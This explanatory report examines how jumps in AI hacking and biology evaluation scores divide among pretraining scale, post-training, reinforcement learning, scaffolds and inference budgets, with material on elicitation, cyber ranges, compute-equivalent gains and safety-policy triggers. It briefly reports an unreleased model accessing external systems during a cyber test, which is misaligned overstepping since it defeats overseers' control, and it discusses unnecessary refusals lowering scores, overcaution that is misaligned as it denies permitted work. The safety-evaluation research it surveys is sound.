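# Separating pretraining scale from post-training, reinforcement learning and scaffolding in dangerous-capability jumps

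## What can change between two models, and why the cause of a jump matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. AI companies and government institutes run these tests in several fields, including hacking and hazardous biology, and the results affect how tightly a company guards a model and whether it releases it. Scores sometimes jump from one model to the next. The developer may have trained the new model on more data with more computation, or changed the later stages of its training. The testers may also have run it with better supporting software or let it work for longer. Attribution is the attempt to find out how much each of these changes contributed to the gain. This is difficult because the changes usually happen together and developers keep many details of their training private.

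### The stages behind a score

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). "Pretraining scale" covers the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. Given a chemistry exam question, a base model may well produce another exam question, because that is what tends to follow in the documents it learned from, even though its weights may contain the chemistry needed to answer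 the first one.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are shifted toward the attempts that score well. For example, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against a set of checks, and programs like the ones that passed become more likely. Post-training alone can change scores a good deal. The developers of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, raised its average on their own tests from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining, according to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Developers can also make many post-trained versions of one base model. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI scrapped the release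 of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 over its poor results on alignment tests, but hopes to do more RL on the same base model for later GPT-6 models.

A trained model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that lets it act. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes and prompts the model for the next step until the task ends. A model looking for a flaw in a program can only read the code and guess if it has no scaffold, but with one, the same weights can run the program, crash it, read the error and try something else.

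The inference budget, meaning the tokens, turns, attempts or money that a model may use on a task, can also change. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gradually raised this budget on its hacking exercises. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of those tasks as failures.

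Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show the best performance it can reach. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line, and picking the best of several candidate answers. Elicitation overlaps with the scaffold and the budget, but those are settings, while elicitation is the effort that goes into finding good ones. For example, a tester might notice that a model keeps abandoning tasks because it misreads one tool's error message, and raise the score by rewriting the message. Testers can't be sure they have found every such fix, so a measured score may be lower than the score better elicitation would produce. Evaluators call this difference the elicitation gap. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation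 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What the tests measure

Most hacking tests are based on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string, so scoring can be automatic. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The basic score is the share of tasks solved. AISI also converts this score into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, at a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. This figure is approximate because AISI timed human experts on a little over a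 third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

A good CTF score means that a model can exploit isolated weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that the model can combine them. Evaluators test that with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a multi-step attack. One AISI range, a mock corporate network called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators report the average number of steps completed, or the number of full completions across, for example, ten attempts. AISI treats a full completion as evidence only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself after someone has gained access. The ranges are easier targets than real networks.

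Biology has no equivalent of the flag, because the outcome that matters happens in a laboratory. The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. Protocol-troubleshooting tests, in which the model must explain why a described experiment went wrong, are more demanding. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A score like that shows that the model can supply knowledge specialists normally pick up through practice, but not whether a beginner could use it.

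Human-uplift tests try to measure that directly. Researchers randomly assign novices to a group with an AI model or a group with only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 novices over eight weeks of laboratory work. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. That is about four people against five, so the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect on completion. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks and found substantial uplift.

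A biology score can measure what a model can do alone or what a person can do with it, and one can change without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should name the actor, the bottleneck that the model removes for that actor, and the barriers that remain. In an uplift trial, the participants also do much of the work of eliciting the model's capabilities, so their lack of skill with the model can hide a real gain.

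### Why two scores do not identify a cause

In a hypothetical example, an old model scores 10% on a set of hacking tasks and a new model scores 60%. Between the two tests, the developer enlarged the pretraining run and added months of RL, while the evaluators rewrote the scaffold and allowed nine attempts per task instead of one.

The extra attempts could account for all of the gain or none of it, and the old model's first score of 10% fits both cases equally well. In the first case, the old model has a 10% chance of solving any given task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is then 1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*, or 61% for nine attempts. The old model would have matched the new one if anyone had rerun it with nine attempts. In the second case, the old model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves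 the others. Extra attempts then add nothing, so the whole gain must come from the other three changes.

Four changes, each made or not made, give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the two published scores cover two of them. Running more combinations helps, though less than one might hope. Say the evaluators test both models under both setups and get these (again invented) results:

| | Old scaffold and budget | New scaffold and budget |
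|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 25% | 60% |

Swapping in the new model adds 15 of the 50 points if it happens before the setup changes, and 40 if it happens afterward. Both figures are correct, but neither alone measures the model's contribution, because half of the gain (25 points) appears only when the new model and the new setup are combined. This pattern is plausible, since AISI found that newer models benefit more from a larger budget than older ones do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report capability across a range of budgets, and control for budget and test protocol when comparing model generations.

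The table also groups pretraining and RL under "new model". Separating them would require applying the new post-training to the old base model, which only the developer can do if the model is closed.

### What depends on the answer

The cause of a jump most immediately affects when a developer should test again. If gains came only from larger pretraining runs, a developer would need to test each new base model only once. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full reassessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic had no metric for what those fine-tuning and elicitation improvements were worth, which it gave as its reason for using calendar time. The July 2026 version of the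 policy drops the fourfold trigger. Under it, the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Other rules have changed in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that in 2025 OpenAI turned to automated tests that could keep up with models changing without full retraining. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, says that more post-training, new tools and a larger inference budget can require a developer to redo its risk assessment. The Act itself still presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and a better scaffold or a larger inference budget doesn't count toward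 that threshold. This matters because capabilities can rise without a new release. AISI found that a later checkpoint (a saved copy from further along in training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had completed before, though there had been no new release in between.

The cause also determines who else could get the same gain. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few groups can afford. Later stages can be far cheaper. They describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned one model on a stronger model's reasoning for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding pretraining. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through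 extra training and human expertise. Armadin employs specialists, though, and AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in skill and access to computation. A gain that depends on 50 million tokens per task also costs money each time it is used, though less as token prices fall.

The cause of a jump matters more when a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. If the base model largely determines what is possible, a careful test before release gives a fair estimate of the danger. But if fine-tuning, scaffolds and budgets add a great deal, a model that scores 10% on the day of release may reach 60% a year later with other people's improvements. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left a margin for this in the case of stolen or modified weights, but acknowledged that the size of those future gains was very difficult to estimate.

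Forecasting is also harder when the cause of a jump is unclear. Large pretraining runs need chips and data centres, which outsiders can count to some extent before the model exists, but they have no similar way to anticipate a better RL recipe. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models that AISI reported on beat that trend as well. The slope also depends on the test settings. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

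### Four views of what drives the jumps

Bengio and colleagues judge that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation when the model is used, though larger pretraining runs still help. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes and whether it makes sense to divide the gains this way.

- On the pretraining view, larger and better base models drive the jumps and the later stages mostly bring out what is already in them, a case that rests on effective-compute accounting.
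- On the post-training view, RL and other later training now produce most of the gain, and the main evidence comes from same-base comparisons, which test models that share a base model and differ only in what the developer did afterward.
- On the scaffold-and-budget view, much of what looks like a better model is better software and more computation around it, which researchers check with scaffold ablations: they hold the model fixed and remove or swap parts of its setup.
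- On the interaction view, each stage changes how much the others are worth, so that any division of a jump into shares holds only for the models and settings that someone actually tested, and the method that suits it is to vary several causes at once.

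## The case for pretraining scale, and measuring progress in effective compute

The strongest version of the pretraining view is that post-training, prompts and scaffolds add nothing to what a model can do. A jump in hacking scores would then come either from a stronger base model or from a better way of drawing on abilities the base model already had.

### Why pretraining might set a ceiling

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, claims that post-training cannot bring out a capability "that was never acquired during pretraining." The main evidence is a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 difficult questions, each paired with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%,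 above the 44.6% of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. About half of the answers in the training examples were wrong, so the model can hardly have learned its mathematics from them. Yang concludes that it could already reason and only had to learn to write its reasoning out.

The experiment supports a weaker claim. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been post-trained by its developer, so the result shows that the ability existed before the last 1,000 examples, but not that it came from pretraining. More post-training also kept helping. A similar model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same competition, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that. Drawing out one ability with 1,000 examples also can't show that RL never adds another. Testing that requires separate experiments.

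Scaling laws give the view a firmer basis. Researchers train models of many sizes and record the loss, a measure of how badly each model predicts the next token. The loss falls along a smooth curve, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give in a common form:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *e*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. The computation for the run is roughly 6*ND*. With the fitted formula, a developer can predict how much a larger run will lower the loss before starting it. A lower loss tends to improve scores on many unrelated tasks, while teaching a model to use a calculator mostly improves its arithmetic. If a new model gets better at hacking, biology and translation at once,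 a larger pretraining run is a natural explanation.

The missing step is whether the advantage of a better base model survives post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control everything the model learned from. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted this law:

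score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C*_RL − log₁₀ *C*_ref)

The first term is the score a model reaches after a fixed reference amount of RL, *C*_ref, and it depends only on the pretraining loss. The second term includes a slope, *g*, which is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL computation adds. This slope depends on model size and on the number of pretraining tokens, *T*. Differences between base models persisted after RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference amount of RL grew, and models with more pretraining data also improved faster under RL. For the larger models, RL barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, whereas more pretraining raised it. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

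This is better evidence than Yang's because the researchers varied pretraining themselves. But RL still matters. For the 20-million-weight model, the share of computation best spent on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues also found that RL on hard puzzles produced correct moves that had been nearly absent. Their largest RL runs used about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

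### From raw computation to effective compute

Developers learn to get more from the same computation, so counting operations is not enough to compare models from different years. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much computation an older method would have needed for the same performance. In an example from a footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a developer uses 3 times as much computation and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". If the pretraining view is right, jumps in dangerous capabilities should follow jumps in effective compute.

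The computation is fairly easy to estimate, but the efficiency is not. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. They fitted a single capability number to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, which makes models comparable even if they never took the same test. They then assumed that capability *S* grows with the logarithm of training computation *F*:

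*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* represents the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families from Meta, since models in one family share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

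The factor of 6 is very uncertain. It is 4 with *k* from the Llama 2 models and 20 with *k* from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues say they do not know why the Llama 3.1 figure is so different.

Treating computation and efficiency as separate factors is also a problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the benefit of better methods depends strongly on the scale of the run and on which older design they are compared with. The computation behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so much of the apparently steady progress in methods may come from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. That would support the pretraining view, because scale would deserve part of the credit now given to methods. But it also means that the two 3s in Anthropic's example need not be independent.

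### The compute-equivalent gain, step by step

Researchers can apply the same idea to a single enhancement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the benefit of one enhancement. They calculate it in four steps:

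1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same computation *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the score from step 2.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

The procedure assumes that every model makes the best use of its training computation, with a good balance between size and data.

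One example is Toolformer, a language model with about 6 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Pretraining the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of training computation. The fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of that. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that had no such tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

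Nobody had trained a plain model that exactly matched Toolformer, so step 3 has no exact answer. But GPT-3 scored lower, so a plain model would presumably have needed more computation than GPT-3 to match it. The CEG is therefore greater than (3.1 × 10²³)/(1.5 × 10²²), which is about 20. On another set of questions, the best comparison was with a smaller model, OPT-66B, and gave a CEG above 7. Toolformer did not improve significantly in translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the CEG there was about 1.

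Davidson and colleagues did this for a range of enhancements, using results that other researchers had already published. Some of their estimates are:

| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | about 1 to more than 20 | about 0.1% | same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 to more than 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
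| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | more than 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in general science, more than 67 in hard mathematics | about 10% | same |

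Most of the enhancements they studied had a CEG above 5. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of pretraining, though the cost of running the model sometimes rose greatly. At face value, this counts against the view that scale is what matters, because a cheap addition could raise a particular score as much as a training run 5 or 20 times larger. A defender of the pretraining view can answer that the additions only drew out capabilities already in the weights, and several did work better on larger models. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use the tools at all.

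These numbers are dated because they describe models from about 2020 to 2023, and developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary post-training. It would therefore be wrong to multiply a 2026 model's training compute by 20 because it can use a search engine.

### Where the accounting fails

A CEG applies only to the benchmark and model family used to measure it. The figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training data for its size, so it was weak for the computation it had used, and comparisons with it overstated the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models from Anthropic, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets, partly because these tasks involved less mathematics. The comparison between Toolformer and GPT-3 has a similar problem, because the two models differ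 in architecture and training data as well as in tools and computation.

The method is also misleading when a larger plain model isn't much better than a smaller one. On an eighth dataset, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, a plain model with 175 billion weights did worse than one with 52 billion. The formula therefore gave step-by-step reasoning a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to cutting the model's training compute by 95%, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The method can also overestimate gains. For the model trained on cleaned scientific text, adding a majority vote over many answers gave a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, when the researchers extended a fitted line far beyond their data. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. A huge CEG may only mean that more pretraining does little for that test.

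Gains from several enhancements can't just be multiplied. If tools are worth a factor of 20 and better prompts a factor of 9, using both on the same task may be worth less than a factor of 180, because they may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too few studies of combined enhancements to measure them.

For dangerous capabilities, the biggest gap is that some enhancements have no CEG. Without a scaffold, a model scores zero on a cyber range however much computation went into its training, so there is no value of *C*′ to put into step 3. Comparing a simple scaffold with a better one would avoid this problem, but in 2023 there was little data for it. CEG is least useful for the multi-step hacking tests where the scaffold matters most. It suits question-and-answer tests in biology better, provided that someone has tested enough plain models of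 different sizes.

### Placing different models on one scale

Many of these failures come from having too few models to compare. Ruan and colleagues tried to solve this by using models that developers had already released. They looked for patterns in the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. One underlying factor, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

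This makes it possible to state any model's ability as an amount of computation. The researchers first combine its benchmark scores into a number *P* for the task of interest. They then use the Llama 2 models, whose training computation is known, to fit the line *P* = *w* log *C* + *b*. Solving for *C* gives the computation that a Llama 2 model would need to do as well:

log *C*_equivalent = (*P* − *b*)/*w*

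A developer can keep its training details secret and still get a place on this scale, because the calculation needs only benchmark scores.

Using the scale and data from only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. Programming ability contributed most to this prediction. They could also predict how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger models. This fits the pretraining view, since simpler abilities that grow with pretraining scale accounted for agent performance without a separate explanation.

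But the scale measures how good a model is without showing why. If RL improves a model's scores in mathematics and programming, its "Llama 2 equivalent" compute rises just as it would after a larger pretraining run. Better data has the same effect, as does a larger inference budget if the testers allow one. Anything that raises scores also raises effective compute in this broad sense, so it can't support the case for pretraining scale unless raw compute rises as well.

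The trend has also changed since 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. After October 2024, every model that set a new high on their scale was a reasoning model, taught in post-training to work through problems at length before answering. Their benchmarks are weighted toward mathematics and reasoning, so the size of the change may not be the same for hacking or biology.

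### The difficulty of GPT-5

GPT-5 is the hardest case for the pretraining view to explain. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The exact amounts are not public.

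Epoch AI's explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with around a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining with the same post-training budget. The tenfold saving is approximate and varies between benchmarks.

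On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With their average slope of 0.168, a gain of 0.56 from computation alone would require a training run e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as large. (Slopes from individual Llama families give anything from 16 to more than 100.) GPT-5's run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so this accounting assigns the whole gain to *b*, the term for better methods. That term includes post-training, better pretraining data and the extra computation that GPT-5 uses to answer at its high setting. A larger final training run therefore probably did not cause the gain, but the comparison does not show how much each of the other causes contributed.

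Defenders of the pretraining view can reasonably reply that OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same post-training as the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller base model is as good as a larger one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model because it lacked the extra time, post-training data and compute for experiments that a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed. If Shen and colleagues' chess results hold at this scale, the larger model would have performed better after the same post-training.

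The savings may also have been temporary. Expanding post-training added little to the total while it made up 1% of the budget, but by one estimate developers were increasing it tenfold every four months. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that growth at this pace could not last much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. But more computation overall would not by itself support the case for pretraining scale, since OpenAI could use it for RL.

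The comparison also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's pretraining arguably belongs in the total too.

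The reply defends the claim that pretraining limits what a model can eventually do, but not the claim that larger pretraining runs cause the jumps evaluators see. Pretraining could set a high limit that developers then spend several years approaching by other means, in which case most of the jumps in that period would come from post-training.

### Compute as a trigger for safety tests

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its policy already included the fourfold trigger for new safety tests and the six-month limit. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the company for promising only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached either one. The May 2025 version of the policy defined the trigger by performance on automated tests in dangerous fields, and used the fourfold figure to specify how much better a model had to be. A gain from post-training could therefore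 count if it showed up in those tests.

The fourfold trigger and the schedule of a few months were probably closer than they look. On Ho and colleagues' average slope, a fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.23 points in capability. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so they would gain that much in roughly five months. If general capability is a fair guide to dangerous capability, dropping the trigger and keeping the schedule lost little in an average period. It would lose more in an unusually fast period, when a model could move well past the old trigger before the next report.

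The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute, to explain what a dangerous acceleration of AI research would look like. If the normal pace is a ninefold effective scaleup in a year, double that pace fits two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Effective compute now helps define a threshold for the speed of AI progress as a whole, and Anthropic no longer uses it to decide when to test a particular model.

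OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the EU's AI Act, depends on the legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own safety rules, does not. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another revision of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cyber test. While it strengthened its safeguards, the company paused its largest planned RL run, which a trigger based only on new pretraining runs would not have covered.

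The main laws count post-training compute, but they measure it in raw operations. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. An operation used for RL therefore counts the same as one used for pretraining, regardless of its effect on the model's capabilities.

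In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an older $202 million model. If cost is a fair stand-in for operations, the newer model counts for about a ninth as many operations, so it could fall below a legal threshold that the older one exceeds. Legislators could close this gap by writing the threshold in effective compute, but whether a model is covered would then depend on an estimate of yearly efficiency gains that currently ranges from 1 to 50 times.

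## The case for post-training, and comparisons on the same base model

On the post-training view, GPT-5 was typical of the period since late 2024, in which developers have got most of their gains from RL and other post-training while the training compute behind the best models has grown slowly. Most of the evidence for this view comes from mathematics, science questions and general agent tasks. Hacking and biology have only a few comparisons, such as biology tests of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, OpenAI's fine-tuning of its open model gpt-oss, and AISI's tests of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

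### Slow growth in compute, faster progress

If larger pretraining runs had caused the recent jumps, the best models should have used far more compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most leading models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, but those runs often didn't produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

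Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that leading models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

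The pattern of gains also suggests that RL caused them. RL, unlike a better base model, should help most on tasks where a computer can check and reward the answer. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, did not accelerate, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Reasoning models have barely improved on benchmarks of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

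This is good evidence that something other than pretraining scale changed, but it can't isolate the effect of RL. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers expanded RL, let models use more computation at test time, and taught them to write out long reasoning. The April 2024 break in the index also came about five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Separating these causes requires comparing models that differ in fewer ways.

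### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Two models built on the same base model share their pretraining, so pretraining can't explain a difference in their scores. The comparison isolates the effect of post-training only if the scaffold, token budget and refusal rate also match.

Even the base model can be hard to define, because pretraining now has several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, gives scores after each stage. The version with 7 billion weights scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests after 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining. After another 0.1 trillion tokens of carefully chosen data, less than 2% more, it scored 59.8. Both checkpoints are base models by the usual definition. Comparing the earlier one with a finished model would wrongly attribute this 36-point gain to post-training.

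The effect of the scaffold is visible in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on much more code. Within Cursor's own harness the improvement was large:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0% | 61.3% |
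| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs) | 65.1% | 73.7% |

But Cursor had trained Composer 2 to work in that harness, and Kimi K2.5 had not been trained in it. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own tests. The gain from Cursor's training is therefore 8.6 points if both models use Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points if Kimi K2.5 is given Moonshot's score. RL also doesn't account for the whole gain, because Cursor first continued pretraining the model on code. When Cursor varied the amount of this extra pretraining on a smaller Qwen model and then applied identical RL, the versions that predicted code better before RL also earned more reward after it.

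The token budget matters because post-training changes how much a model writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, produces two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off. Setting the same upper limit for both models doesn't solve this, because one may still use far more tokens than the other.

Refusals can look like a lack of skill. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored those tasks as zero. This is more likely to happen on tests of hacking and biology than on tests of ordinary programming. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. If a drop of that size took refusals from 20 to 11 on a set of 100 hacking tasks, the newer model could solve up to nine more tasks without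 being any better at hacking.

*Olmo 3* comes closest to meeting all these conditions, because it tests the same model after each stage of post-training with the same settings. On AIME 2025, the version with 32 billion weights scored 66.2% after fine-tuning on worked examples, 70.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 72.5% after RL. An updated version, Olmo 3.1, scored 78.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores after the same three stages were 85.3%, 85.2% and 85.4%. Post-training improved reasoning and left knowledge almost unchanged, which fits the idea that different capabilities depend on different stages. But RL added less to the AIME score than the stage before it, so evidence that post-training improves a capability does not always show that RL does.

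### How outsiders find pairs, and why the base may differ

Anyone studying closed models has to infer the base model from indirect evidence, but developers who build on open models sometimes name theirs. For example, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, and that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

Training data cutoff dates offer a clue to whether two models share a base. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. The first two might share a base, while Opus 4.7 probably had at least some new pretraining. A matching date is weak evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has a date of August 2025 and Anthropic sells it as a different class of model. A press report, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5,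 its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, suggests that comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 would mix the effects of a new base and new post-training.

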